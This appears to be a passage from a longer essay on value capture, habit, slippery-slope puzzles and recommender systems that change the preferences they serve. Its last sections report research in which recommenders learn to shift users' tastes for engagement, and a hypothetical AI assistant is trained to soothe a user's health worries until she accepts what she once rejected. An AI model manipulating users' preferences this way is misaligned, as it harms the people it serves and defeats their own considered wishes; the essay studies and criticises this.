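Nguyen accepts that perverse incentives could explain the law schools' behaviour, yet he later lists universities that chase rankings among his examples of capture. Both claims may be right, because his definition of capture covers groups as well as individuals. A ranking might dominate a school's reasoning even if everyone who works there resents it. His better example of a captured group comes from the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, who studied the Human Development Index, the United Nations' ranking of countries by quality of life. Its creators warned loudly that the ranking was a gross oversimplification, and they attached no concrete reward to a high place. Governments still became very keen to climb it, although prestige is itself a kind of reward.

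### What people gain and what they give up

Metrics are attractive partly because they are pleasant to use. Ordinary values are hard to state, they conflict, and people often can't tell whether they have lived up to them. A game relieves people of this uncertainty because its aim and score are clear, and a step target brings some of that relief into everyday life. It also gets people moving, which is why they buy fitness wristbands.

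A number is also easy to defend to other people. A lecturer could spend an evening explaining why her strangest seminar was her best, but her whole department understands a high evaluation score at once. Nguyen adds that people tend to trust whatever they can take in easily. Psychologists have found, for instance, that people are more willing to accept a claim in a more legible font. Numbers are easy to take in because they are so familiar.

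When people adopt a fixed metric as a value, they stop adjusting that value to their own lives. Nguyen bases this argument on the work of another philosopher, Elijah Millgram. People try out a goal, notice whether life under it feels absorbing or dreary, and revise it. Nguyen did this with rock climbing. He began by trying to advance up the standard difficulty scale, which made him miserable. He then looked for elegant climbs and tried to do them as delicately as he could, and he came home from trips happy. Someone who adopts a fixed metric doesn't make such revisions and will probably end up with a value that fits them worse.

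Nguyen thinks better metrics wouldn't solve the problem, because institutions need measures that strangers can apply in the same way everywhere. He borrows an example from the historian Theodore Porter. The English once measured land in hides. A hide was enough land to support an average family, so it was smaller in a fertile valley than on poor ground, and only locals could judge it properly. A distant government can administer acres far more easily, but a farm's acreage doesn't show whether a family can live on it.

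Helping to set the target doesn't remove the problem either. In a slightly fictionalised example from his own life, Nguyen joined colleagues who were defending the humanities at his university against budget cuts. They agreed to press for 5 per cent more faculty posts and a 20 per cent increase in the representation of people of colour. He also wanted more creative work from new hires, but nobody could track creativity over the years, so they left it out. Nguyen calls it value swamping when a jointly made target comes to dominate its makers' own thinking. He doesn't want to abolish such targets, and he thinks a clear shared number is worth having for cutting carbon emissions, despite its drawbacks. He would use such targets only within the joint effort and leave musical taste or family life to smaller groups and individuals.

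This argument is about how well people's lives go. Nguyen is undecided whether capture also damages autonomy. An earlier version of his paper argued that it did, but he dropped that argument because even very autonomous people get many of their values from others.

The argument also does not fully explain why people would keep a metric that fits them badly. If life under such a metric feels dreary, that feeling should prompt them to revise it, as it did when Nguyen was climbing by the difficulty scale. To do lasting harm, capture must also keep people from noticing the feeling or acting on it. Nguyen gives reasons to expect this, such as that people lose the pleasure of clarity when they start adjusting a metric, but he has no evidence of how often it happens.

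### Telling capture from ordinary use

A woman can use a step count as a rough guide to health without value capture if she stays in charge of the target. After a few months, she asks whether she feels better and moves more easily, and she changes or drops the target if she doesn't. An observer may not be able to tell her apart from a woman whose values have been captured, because both walk 10,000 steps a day.

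Whether a woman values her step count for its own sake or only as a measure of her health may not show until the two diverge, and she may not know herself. If she hurts her knee, she might rest, or she might limp round the block at eleven at night. If her tracker's battery dies halfway through a long walk, the second half might feel wasted. She might also be unwilling to swap a walk for a swim. Nguyen has heard many people say that they put on a Fitbit for the sake of health or happiness and found years later that they had forgotten that goal.

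Even a worrying answer can have an innocent explanation. A woman who has abandoned every previous exercise plan might refuse to miss a day because she knows one missed day will lead to another.

### When a simpler aim works better

Ridge (2021), in *The Value of Value Capture*, argues that value capture leaves some people better off. He was replying to Nguyen's 2020 book on games, which had raised the worry about it. Ridge points out that "wrong values" can mean false values or values that make a person's life go worse. False values usually do make life go worse, but he thinks addiction is an exception.

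Suppose a woman at high risk of alcoholism would ideally have an occasional glass of wine with dinner. Any one drink is very unlikely to make her an alcoholic, so on each evening the pleasure outweighs the risk. But the risks accumulate. If each drink carried an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of addiction (an invented figure), the chance over a thousand drinks would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. She would be safer believing that a drink is never worth it, although that is false. Ridge suggests that an app such as Nomo, which tracks to the minute how long a user has been sober and awards chips for milestones, might help her keep believing it.

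He has no trial showing that it would, and he concedes that the strictest beliefs can backfire. Some evidence suggests that people who think a single drink will ruin them are more likely to binge after a slip. He claims only that capture can be good for someone, and his case shows that it can.

Nguyen could accept this, since his 2024 paper treats capture as a trade-off that is sometimes worth making. He could also reply that the drinker isn't captured, because her rule serves her family and her career. But he takes it as a sign of control that people review the metric in light of their fuller values. She can't safely do that with the wine list in front of her, and even a calm review in the morning might show her that the belief is false. So she seems to be captured, and better off for it. She would probably also accept the whole history of the change if someone described it to her, so value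 capture need not be value erosion.

### Are inherited values any better?

Traditions also supply ready-made values, and Nguyen doesn't object to those as long as people treat them as a starting point. A friend taught him to love jazz, and he suspects she would have been disappointed if, ten years later, he still valued exactly what she did.

Many traditions leave little room for that kind of adjustment, though. A novice in a strict monastery accepts the rule as given, while a walker can decide that 6,000 steps are enough. If the novice never makes the rule his own, he fits Nguyen's definition better than the walker does.

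A more promising difference between ready-made and inherited values is who adjusted them. Improvising comedians refined their rule of accepting and building on each other's suggestions over many performances, and they had to live with the results. Nobody refined the law school formula that way, since the magazine chose the weights. But inherited values aren't always better, because many old moral codes suited husbands and landlords better than the people who had to obey them. Ready-made values seem worse than inherited ones only when the people who live by them had no part in shaping them and still can't.

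### Getting out

Nguyen returned to the subject in *The Score*, a book for general readers published in January 2026. He asks why scores make games feel so alive yet drain the life from institutions and everyday work, as the Tanner Humanities Center's *Scoring systems, games, and value capture* puts it. Part of his answer is a distinction between goals and purposes. A woman playing cards with her grandmother has the goal of winning, but her purpose is to spend the evening together, which she can do even if she loses every hand. Her goal ends with the game, whereas a school's or an employer's ranking continues from day to day.

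The book opens with his own value capture. In an interview that Daily Nous quotes in *Value Capture in Philosophy*, he says he took up philosophy because he loved questions such as the meaning of life. In graduate school he learned that philosophers rank their journals and departments. He became obsessed with moving up the rankings and ended up writing technical work that bored him. According to 99% Invisible's *The Score*, he nearly left the profession after ten years, before he abandoned the metrics and followed his curiosity.

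Nguyen's account is better evidence of a change in values than the law school data, because he describes what he cared about before, during and after the change. Incentives played a part here too, since a young philosopher's job prospects can depend on where he publishes. Nguyen also recovered, so he can't have lost the old value completely. It is hard to know how typical he is, because people who never notice such a loss don't write books about it.

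Martin (2026) notes in *Book Review* that Nguyen calls it "incredibly hard" for other people to escape a measurement that has replaced their values, and says he has no great answer. Business schools may offer part of an answer. Several publications rank them, whereas law schools have had one dominant list. Sauder and Espeland interviewed 30 business school administrators, and the deans among them said that having several rankings made small changes in rank matter less and left outsiders somewhat more sceptical. An applicant who finds a different school at the top of each list has to ask what she wants from a school before she can decide which list to believe.

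## Overuse, habit and a long run of small choices

An academic who has come to judge her work by its citations has changed her aim. But people can also neglect what they value for years without changing their aims. For example, a woman might plan every morning to read that night, then spend most evenings scrolling through her phone and wishing she were reading. Whether she is losing a value or only failing to act on it depends partly on why this keeps happening.

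### Planning one thing and doing another

Economists often explain such lapses by present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to whatever happens now. A standard way of writing it, which goes back to a 1997 paper by David Laibson, is

*U* = *u*(today) + β × [*u*(tomorrow) + *u*(the day after) + …]

where each *u* is how good or bad a day is and β is a number between zero and one. (The full version also includes an ordinary discount rate, which this example can do without.) If β is 0.7, anything that isn't happening today counts for 30 per cent less than it would if it were.

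Suppose that staying up with her phone gives the woman 10 units of pleasure tonight and 12 units of tiredness tomorrow. Tonight, tomorrow's tiredness counts for only 8.4, which is less than the pleasure, so she stays up. When she thinks about the same evening a week ahead, both the pleasure and the tiredness lie in the future. The pleasure counts for 7 and the tiredness for 8.4, so she plans to put the phone away. Her views on phones and tiredness don't change during the week, but when the evening arrives the pleasure is immediate and counts for the full 10, so she stays up anyway.

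Impatience alone wouldn't produce this conflict. If she took 30 per cent off for *every* day of delay, she would still stay up on the night, but she would also have planned to, because planning further ahead would shrink both numbers in the same proportion. With present bias, she prefers an early night on every day except the day she has to choose. That is a reason, though not a conclusive one, to treat the plan rather than the lapse as what she really wants, since people also make plans that are too strict and are better off breaking them.

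Heavy use needn't involve this kind of conflict. In 1988 Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy proposed a theory of rational addiction, in which people take into account that using something now will make them want it more later. A man might foresee that an hour of an online game each night will grow into three, decide that the other players' company is worth it, and carry on as he planned. To an observer, his behaviour would look much like that of the woman with the phone.

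The two can be told apart by how they prepare for the future. If the man learned that the game would become expensive next month, he would start cutting back now, because a weaker habit would make it easier to play less then. He would not pay for a lock on his phone, because he expects to stick to his plan without one. The woman might pay for the lock if she has noticed that her plans keep failing.

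### The digital addiction experiment

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022), in *Digital Addiction*, looked for both kinds of behaviour in about 2,000 American adults. They recruited them through Facebook and Instagram advertisements in the spring of 2020 and asked them to install an app that recorded how they used their Android phones. The study focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which took up 153 minutes of the average participant's day. (Because of the browsers, "social media" is a slightly loose name for this total.)

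The economists offered a random quarter of the participants $2.50 for every hour by which they cut this use during one three-week period. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39 per cent, compared with people who had no such offer. After the payments stopped, use was still 19 minutes a day lower over the next three weeks and 12 minutes lower, about 8 per cent, over the three weeks after that. This lasting reduction is good evidence of habit.

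The participants had known about the payments three weeks in advance. According to Allcott and colleagues, people who fully took their habits into account would have cut their use by about 16 minutes a day during that time, to make the paid weeks easier. In the second half of the waiting period, participants cut it by about two minutes a day. They predicted quite accurately that the payments would have a lasting effect, so they understood how habits work but didn't act on it. This counts against rational addiction as an explanation of most of these people's behaviour.

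A separate random draw let 60 per cent of the participants set a daily time limit for each app on their phones. When an app reached its limit, the phone blocked it, and most users who wanted more time had to wait two to 20 minutes or couldn't get it at all. Although nobody paid them to use the limits, 89 per cent set limits tight enough to restrict them at some point, and 78 per cent still had such limits in the last weeks of the study. Use of the six apps fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, over 12 weeks, although roughly half of that time moved to other apps.

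On average, participants were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the limits for three weeks, whereas Becker and Murphy's consistent planner would have given up nothing. The participants more closely resemble the woman with the phone, and like her they were slightly too optimistic. Those who had neither limits nor payments repeatedly underestimated their future use by about six minutes a day.

Allcott and colleagues then put the results of both treatments into an economic model and estimated that self-control problems cause 31 per cent of use of the apps, or about 48 minutes a day. That is more than twice the reduction from the limits. The estimate is larger because the model includes the long-run effects of habit, in which an extra half-hour tonight also makes the apps more tempting tomorrow.

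The 31 per cent figure is less certain than the measured effects. If the model were right, the limits should have become more effective as old habits faded, but in the experiment their effect shrank slightly. The economists acknowledge this and suggest that people may have become less motivated to use the limits.

People also vary widely around this average. *Digital addiction* (2026), a policy brief by the same economists, estimates that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22 per cent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 per cent.

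Using the apps less didn't make people much happier. In the group that received payments, an index of well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations, which is small compared with the ordinary differences between people. The rise came mainly from better concentration and less distraction. In the group with limits, the rise was 0.04 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from chance. Neither group showed a significant change in happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression.

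The monetary loss per person is also modest. Allcott and colleagues put the cost of overuse at $4.62 per person over three weeks, or about $20.3 billion a year across 254 million American users. They compare this with consumer surplus, the value people get from something beyond what they pay for it. Estimates for individual social media platforms run from $50 billion to more than $300 billion a year in the United States. So the woman may use her phone more than she would like and still be much better off with it than without it.

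These figures come from an unusual group at an unusual time. Of the roughly 3.3 million people who saw the advertisements, 1,933 were in the main analysis. The pandemic had just begun, feeds of short videos were less common than they are now, and nobody in the study was under 18. Some of this may have made the estimates too low, since the effect of self-control problems rose when Allcott and colleagues adjusted the sample to look more like American adults in general. But their surveys guided people through setting limits that matched their own ideal, and they think that offering the feature without this guidance would have achieved less. They also couldn't record what people did on other devices, and their model leaves out how one person's use can draw in friends.

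### Overuse is not loss of values

The experiment measured overuse by people whose values persisted, not loss of values. A participant set a limit of an hour because she still thought two hours was too much. If she had stopped thinking so, she would have set no limit, and the economists would have counted her as having no self-control problem. At the start of the study, 42 per cent of participants said they used their phones the right amount. Many of them surely did. Others may have given up years earlier on whatever they used to do in the evenings, and the economists couldn't tell the two groups apart in a 12-week study.

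The 2026 brief's distinction between addictive and merely engaging features has the same limitation. Allcott and colleagues call a feature addictive if people use it in the moment but would prefer not to have it if they were choosing in advance. This is a sensible definition for laws on addictive design. But if a feature slowly changed what people wanted in advance, until they no longer wished to be without it, it would stop counting as addictive. Allcott and colleagues also suggest that adolescents may not yet have formed long-run preferences about social media, in which case they could overuse it without going against any plan of their own.

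Overuse might still lead to erosion. It is uncomfortable to keep doing less of something than one thinks one should, and people can end the discomfort by changing either what they do or what they want. In the experiment, they mostly changed what they did. People said how much further they would ideally cut their phone use, and the payments reduced that figure by about nine percentage points. But the woman with the phone has no payments or limits to help her, and after enough failed evenings she may find it easier to decide that she was never much of a reader. Like Elster's fox, she would have adjusted her wants to what she was managing to get. The experiment provides no evidence of how often this happens.

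### The pill and the dial

Some overuse consists of making the same small decision many times in a row. In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, a 2012 post, the blogger Scott Alexander describes playing the computer game Civilization on a work night. He plans to stop at midnight, but when midnight comes, ten more minutes of play seem well worth ten minutes of lost sleep, so he decides to stop at 12:10 instead. At 12:10 he reasons the same way, and he is still playing at sunrise. Present bias explains each decision to keep playing, but he loses a night's sleep because he makes so many of them.

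Alexander compares this with a thought experiment about Gandhi. Someone offers Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that would turn him into a murderer, and he refuses. He accepts the same sum for a pill that would make him only 1 per cent less reluctant to kill, because he would still be very unlikely to hurt anyone and the money could save lives. Thinking it over calmly, he might be willing to take five of these pills and no more. But after five pills he cares a little less about pacifism, and losing another 5 per cent from this new level seems fine to him. He accepts the next 5 per cent for the same reason, and eventually he is killing everyone he can find in Delhi.

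*The puzzle of the self-torturer* (Quinn, 1990) had already described a similar descent in which nobody's values change. A man permanently wears a device that passes an electric current through his body, with a dial that runs from 0 to 1,000. Each week he may turn it up by one setting in return for $10,000, but he can't turn it down again. He feels no difference between one setting and the next, so each turn looks like free money. But the high settings are agonising, and once he reaches them he would gladly return all the money to go back to zero.

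Quinn thought that "most of us are like [the self-torturer] in one way or another". Futility Closet's *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2013) quotes ordinary examples from his paper. One more bite won't make anyone look fatter, but many bites will, and pleasant moments of idleness can add up to a wasted life.

The self-torturer hates pain as much at setting 900 as he did at zero, so he is horrified by what he has done. Gandhi isn't horrified, because his standard of judgement has changed too. Only Gandhi has lost a value, because the self-torturer still judges his terrible injury by the standard he started with. If the self-torturer asked his friends for help, they would know at once that something was wrong, while Gandhi would tell his friends that he was perfectly happy.

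### Where to stop

A small model with invented numbers shows how a moving standard can lead someone so far. Each step brings a benefit of 3, and being *k* steps away from the starting point does a harm of *k*², judged by the values the person had at the start. The harm is therefore small at first and grows by more with each step.

After each step, though, the person judges the next one from her new position. The next step is always only one away, so she counts a loss of 1 and a gain of 3, and every step seems worth taking. The table compares the result by the original standard with the sum of her judgements along the way.

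| Steps taken | Total benefit | Cost by the original standard | Net result by the original standard | Sum of the step-by-step judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 6 |
| 5 | 15 | 25 | −10 | 10 |
| 10 | 30 | 100 | −70 | 20 |
| 20 | 60 | 400 | −340 | 40 |

By the original standard, she does best to stop after one or two steps, so a fixed stopping point belongs there. The second step adds 3 to both the benefit and the cost, so it makes no difference. The third wipes out everything she has gained, and any further step leaves her worse off than if she had never started.

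Unfortunately, the stopping point will look pointless when she reaches it, because the next step will again seem to be worth 2. Alexander suggests choosing what he calls a Schelling fence, an arbitrary point that stands out enough for a person to treat it as a real boundary. Midnight is a good one for the game. If he plays past it, no later time stands out in the same way, so at midnight he can see himself as choosing between going to bed and probably playing all night. That is a much easier choice than midnight against 12:10. Gandhi might need something stronger, such as giving his most valued possessions to a friend with instructions to destroy them if he takes a sixth pill. (This would be a commitment device, a restriction a person accepts now in order to control what they do later.)

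The boundary may also have to be extremely reliable. If the person in the model would go to step 20 whenever it failed, then by her original standard she gains 2 if it holds and loses 340 if it doesn't, so starting is worthwhile only if she is more than 99.4 per cent sure that it will hold. If the slope ended at step five, she would need to be only 84 per cent sure. When the slope is long and the first steps bring little, refusing to start may be the sensible choice for anyone who has broken a few resolutions, although Alexander thinks it would be odd for Gandhi to refuse even the first pill.

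The arithmetic doesn't show that the original standard is the right one, and a person's earlier self isn't always the better judge. A man gradually losing a prejudice would still have nearly all of it if he had resolved never to let it fall below 95 per cent of its original strength, and had kept to that.

A fixed stopping point protects whatever values people have when they set it, good or bad. It makes most sense when something unrelated to a value's worth is weakening that value. Gandhi's pills are such a case, since he takes them for some reason other than having found a flaw in pacifism.

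### Whether one of the steps must be a mistake

The model doesn't solve the self-torturer's problem, which is that he can't find any turn of the dial that makes things noticeably worse. If his losses rose like those in the table and he judged them by his original standard, he would see that the third step loses him 5 and gains him only 3, and he would stop.

Some philosophers think such a turn must exist anyway. Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, discuss a version of this view from Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy. Suppose the man first tries the settings many times in different orders and describes how each one feels. He might call one setting "slightly painful" 96.3 per cent of the time and the next 96 per cent. This is evidence that the second setting hurts slightly more. Once he takes such differences into account, he should find a point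 where the extra pain is no longer worth the extra money.

Tenenbaum and Raffman reply with an example about smoking. Suppose each cigarette gives the same pleasure and carries the same small chance of causing cancer, however many the person has smoked before. Every cigarette then offers the same trade, so a smoker who judges each one separately, and whose preferences don't change, must either always smoke or never smoke. But someone who enjoys a few cigarettes and then quits for her health seems perfectly rational.

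Quinn's answer was that the self-torturer should choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and stick to it. But when the self-torturer gets there, he will still prefer one more turn, and it isn't obvious why an old plan should overrule what he wants now. Tenenbaum and Raffman think he can stop rationally without relying on such a plan. They say he is pursuing a "vague project", one that he doesn't complete at any definite moment.

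Writing a book is a project of this kind. On any Sunday afternoon, the writer could read one more newspaper article and still finish the book. But if she did so every time she felt like it, she would never finish. The project requires her to do enough work overall. It also *permits* her to work at times when she would otherwise prefer the newspaper, even though no particular hour of work is necessary.

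The self-torturer's vague project is to live a life relatively free of pain. This permits him to stop at, say, setting 30, although another turn would bring him money and no noticeable pain. It also requires him to stop somewhere before the pain becomes too bad. If he goes on to the end, the whole series of turns is irrational, even though no single turn was.

It follows that accepting a single turn of the dial can be reasonable even though accepting every turn in a series is not. To make this plausible, Tenenbaum and Raffman imagine a man who forgets each turn and has no reason to expect another. He accepts the money every time and ends up in agony, but he seems unlucky rather than foolish. The ordinary self-torturer does not have this excuse, because he knows he is in a series.

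Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, thinks the puzzle is a form of the ancient paradox of the heap. Taking one grain from a heap of sand never seems to turn it into something else, yet five grains are not a heap. So the principle that one grain never makes a difference must be false somewhere, although nobody can say where. Elson argues that the same is true of the principle that one more turn is always worth taking for $10,000. If he is right, the self-torturer can follow the usual rule of doing whatever is best at each moment, but can't tell exactly when it requires him to stop. White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, finds both the appeal to earlier plans and Tenenbaum and Raffman's approach incomplete.

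The practical advice is much the same whoever is right. The self-torturer has to stop at a point where he sees no special reason to stop, so it helps to choose that point in advance.

Looking after people by feeding them is also a vague project. No single dinner was essential to it, so the man with the meal service could reasonably order in on any given Tuesday. But he had to cook often enough, and over two years he didn't. In the early months he was perhaps more like the self-torturer. If someone had told him then how many dinners he had ordered in, he might have been dismayed and started cooking again. By the end he was more like Gandhi, because the total no longer bothered him.

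If values often fade in this order, the best time to count lapses is early, while the person still minds them. The thought experiments can't show how often that happens, and a 12-week study of phone use is too short to show it. But a rule such as cooking every Sunday would have taken the man very little effort, and he would have noticed a missed Sunday much sooner than he noticed a missed Tuesday.

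## Systems that change the preferences they serve

The meal service sent the man the same lasagne whether or not he still cared about cooking. Many online services instead adjust to each user. A recommender system is a program that picks which videos, posts or products to show someone, usually from more than anyone could look through. It learns from what people choose, and what it shows them can affect what they choose next.

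Imagine a woman who opens a video app to find out how to prune her roses.

1. The app offers her several videos. She skips one about pruning and watches one about a feud between two gardeners.
2. From this and earlier choices, the app estimates what she likes.
3. It uses the estimate to select the next videos, so she gets more of the feud.
4. Watching them changes her a little. She gets to know the characters, and after a month she may want the next instalment more than she wants to know about roses.
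5. Her new choices reflect her new tastes, and the app updates its estimate.

A good bookseller goes through similar steps with a regular customer, who may be grateful for it. The app can go wrong at step 2 if it misreads what the user wants. It can also go wrong at step 4 if it does better by its own measure when her tastes change, and only this second failure would threaten her values directly.

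### Mistaking behaviour for preference

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) imagine a platform that aims only to make its users happy but can observe only their behaviour. They compare it to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping someone will take it away.

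In their model, a user has an impulsive side and a considered side, and the considered side's preferences are the ones that count. Each item is worth *v* on average to her considered side while she is still interested, and it costs her *W* in time she could have spent elsewhere. After each item, there is a probability *q* that she is still interested. There is also a probability *p* that the item hooks her impulsive side, in which case she goes straight to the next one without asking herself whether to stop. Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* "moreishness". The expected benefit of a visit is

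(*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

and its expected length, in items, is

1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

In both formulas, the first term covers the part of the visit she wanted, and the second covers the time she stays after she has had enough.

Suppose, with invented figures, that *W* is 1, *v* is 2 and *q* is 0.8. If nothing on the platform is moreish, so that *p* is 0, the user looks at five items on average and gains 5. If *p* is 0.5, she looks at six and gains 4. At 0.8 she looks at nine and gains 1, and at five-sixths she looks at ten and gains nothing. If *p* rises any further, a visit would leave her worse off than staying away, and she can foresee this, so she stops coming. A platform that kept adjusting its content to lengthen her visits would double their length and then lose her as a user.

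But visits can also double in length because the content has improved. If *q* rises from 0.8 to 0.9 and nothing is moreish, she again looks at ten items, but gains 10. A platform that records only visit length can't distinguish the two cases.

Moreishness is not always bad either, since gripping content is often better. Suppose *v* rises by 0.8 times *p*. She is then best off when *p* is 0.5, where she gains 6, but her visits keep getting longer until *p* is about 0.9, where she gains nothing.

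Because this platform is already meant to benefit its users, removing advertising wouldn't solve its problem. It would need evidence of what people value other than how long they stay. But the woman in the model, like the woman with the phone, only overuses the platform, and her values about what is worth watching never change.

### How training can favour changed users

A system can also do better because its users have changed. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, consider a recommender judged by how well it predicts what people will click. The same improvement in its score can come from the system getting better at predicting or from its users becoming easier to predict.

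They tested this on a simulated news site. Readers became more interested in whatever kind of story the site put at the top, and those who disliked the top story came back less often. Each recommender learned only to predict the next click, so its training did not reward it for changing readers' interests. In some runs, though, 20 recommenders learned side by side, and every ten steps a program replaced the least accurate fifth with copies of the most accurate fifth.

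With this extra selection, accuracy rose faster, but readers' interests also changed faster and further. A recommender that made its readers more predictable, even by chance, scored better, so the program was more likely to copy it.

Krueger and colleagues' simulation shows that a change in the training method can make a system exploit drift in readers' interests, even when the target stays the same. They built the drift into the simulation, so their result isn't evidence that real readers drift. They also tried to prevent the exploitation by repeatedly moving recommenders between separate copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from its own earlier influence. This worked in two simpler tests but not on the simulated news site.

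Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, simulated recommenders that do plan ahead. The simulated users gradually adopt tastes they expect the system to satisfy, much as Elster's fox stopped wanting the grapes. Some tastes also make users more predictable, which lets a recommender get more engagement from them. One recommender maximised engagement at each step and another maximised the total over time. A third also planned ahead, but its training gave equal weight to three ways of judging the content. The table shows each recommender's average score on all three.

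| Content judged by | Short-sighted | Planning ahead | Planning ahead, with the extra measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' tastes at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| The tastes they started with | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| The tastes they would have had if shown random content | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The recommender that planned ahead got the most engagement, but its recommendations were worth nothing when judged by the tastes its users started with. An ordinary engagement metric would show only the top row, where this recommender scores highest.

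As expected, the third recommender does better on the lower two rows, since it was trained on them. However, its engagement was about 30 per cent lower than that of the recommender that planned ahead freely. Carroll and colleagues call this a slight expense, but a company that depends on engagement might disagree.

Making every system short-sighted wouldn't reliably help either. The short-sighted recommender in the simulation also shifted its users' tastes, though less. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that some bad influence benefits a system only in the short run. Clickbait gets a click today but reduces the user's trust in the platform, so a system optimised over a longer horizon has an incentive to avoid it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason.

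### Evidence from real platforms

A simulated user changes in whatever way the programmer specifies. Carroll and colleagues set up their 2022 simulation so that a system would gain by shifting users' preferences. They said at the time that nobody had measured how much unwanted influence of this kind happens in practice.

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that platforms already shape what people care about, citing several studies of real users. In one experiment on 689,003 Facebook users, altering people's feeds changed the emotions they expressed. In another, people who gave up Facebook before the 2018 American elections followed the news less, became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being. Other research found that recommender systems make people's consumption more alike over time without making them more satisfied.

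The first experiment shows that the selection of posts can affect people, but writing gloomier posts is very different from changing one's values. The second is closer to evidence of changed values, because polarisation involves lasting attitudes. But people who leave Facebook give up their friends' posts, the arguments and the time they spent there as well as the ranking, so the experiment can't show which of these had been polarising them. The convergence in what people consume might mean that their tastes have converged, or only that they choose from similar options.

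To isolate the feedback loop, an experiment would have to give similar people different rankings on the same platform, ask about their values before and after, and then put everyone back on the same ranking. If the difference disappeared within a week, the ranking had probably changed what people were thinking about. A difference that lasted a year would be much stronger evidence of a change in values.

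### Earlier and later preferences

Even if a system knew exactly what people wanted at every moment, it could still change what they want. In an example from a 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues, Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order her a burger. If training rewarded the assistant for her eventual satisfaction, it might have learned to soothe her worries about her health because that worked better than encouraging her to eat well. She ends up content with an outcome that would have horrified her when she made the first request.

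The instruction "satisfy the user's preferences" therefore doesn't determine what the assistant should do. To make the problem precise, Carroll and colleagues adapted a standard model of decision-making in which an agent tries to collect as much reward as possible. Normally a fixed rule assigns the rewards. In their version, the user's preferences assign them, and those preferences can change, partly because of what the agent does.

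In the simplest case, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob hates the idea, so he rates the first exposure at −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates every later one at +100. A system that adds up his ratings as they come in breaks even after the second exposure and is 100 ahead after the third. Over any period longer than two steps, its best policy is to convert him.

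Using only Bob's original preferences would protect him here, but it fails in other cases. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system first learns what he wants, it will keep him that way, and if he recovers, it will convert him again. The rule can also make people miserable. Carroll and colleagues borrow a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet although he would dislike the life. A system that served that ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however much he came to hate it.

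They compare eight rules. One judges everything by the person's final preferences, which gives the system an even stronger incentive to influence them. Another uses the preferences the person would have had without the system, but it can't help anyone improve on those preferences, and it can still push the would-be poet into poetry. A third requires somebody to choose one set of preferences as the correct one.

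Their most cautious rule lets the system act only in ways that every version of the person would rate at least as highly as inaction. The system may still change the person if no version of them objects. But Bob's two selves disagree so completely that the system can do nothing for him.

Ratings alone are not enough to decide which Bob should count. Suppose a man dreads his first singing lesson, rates it at −100, and loves every one after that. His ratings match Bob's, yet hardly anyone would object to the lessons. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that changing the story without changing the mathematics can make the same influence seem desirable. The cases differ in how the change came about and whether the person could still see through it or reverse it, and the ratings don't record either.

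### A limit on influence

Kanwal and Tran don't try to pick the right preferences. They would limit how far a system may move them. Their proposal compares a person's expected preferences under the system with those expected under a baseline, such as minimal intervention. If *g*(*t*) is the distance between the two at time *t*, the system must satisfy

*g*(0) + *g*(1) + … + *g*(*T*) ≤ *B*

and *g*(*t*) ≤ δ at every step, where *B* is a total budget for influence and δ is a ceiling.

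Suppose we could score, out of 100, how interested the woman with the roses is in learning about gardening. Without the app her score would stay at 60, and with it the score falls by a point a week. Let the budget *B* be 50 and the ceiling δ be 8. The gap between the two scores breaks the ceiling in the ninth week, when it reaches 9, and the running total of the weekly gaps breaks the budget in the tenth, when it reaches 55. The limits would reveal a slow decline that neither she nor the app's designers had noticed.

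Kanwal and Tran describe the ceiling as a limit on the speed of change, but as written it limits the size of the gap. A drop of eight points in one week would pass, while the slow decline fails in week nine. A speed limit would cap how much the gap can grow from one week to the next.

Averages can also hide influence. If a feed made half its users more left-wing and the other half equally more right-wing, their average position might not change. To detect this, a regulator has to compare views person by person or include the spread of views in the comparison.

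The choice of baseline matters even more, and Kanwal and Tran leave it open. They suggest that an educational system might be compared with a human tutor. In their 2022 simulation, Carroll and colleagues used a recommender that picks content at random as a stand-in for having no recommender. But a random selection of uploads isn't neutral, because it favours whatever people upload most. Nobody can observe what a particular user would have become without the app, so someone has to estimate it from a model or from people who didn't use the app.

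If the company chooses the baseline, it might propose last year's version of its own feed. Each new version could then stay within the limit while the total change grew every year, much as Gandhi's willingness to take the next pill depended on how many he had already taken. A baseline fixed at the start would prevent this, but it would become less and less realistic, since people's values would have changed over ten years anyway.

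The limits would also block good changes, because they restrict how far someone's preferences can move from a baseline, whether the change is for better or worse. A man who stops despising his foreign neighbours after watching films about their lives has moved away from his baseline, and so has one who starts despising them. Kanwal and Tran concede that a no-intervention baseline is inadequate where someone's existing path involves addiction, discrimination or violence.

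Besides the limits, they would require, among other things, that the system not make people's factual errors worse and that people endorse what happened to them. But their endorsement test uses the person's preferences at the end of the period, so Bob the conspiracy theorist would pass it easily.

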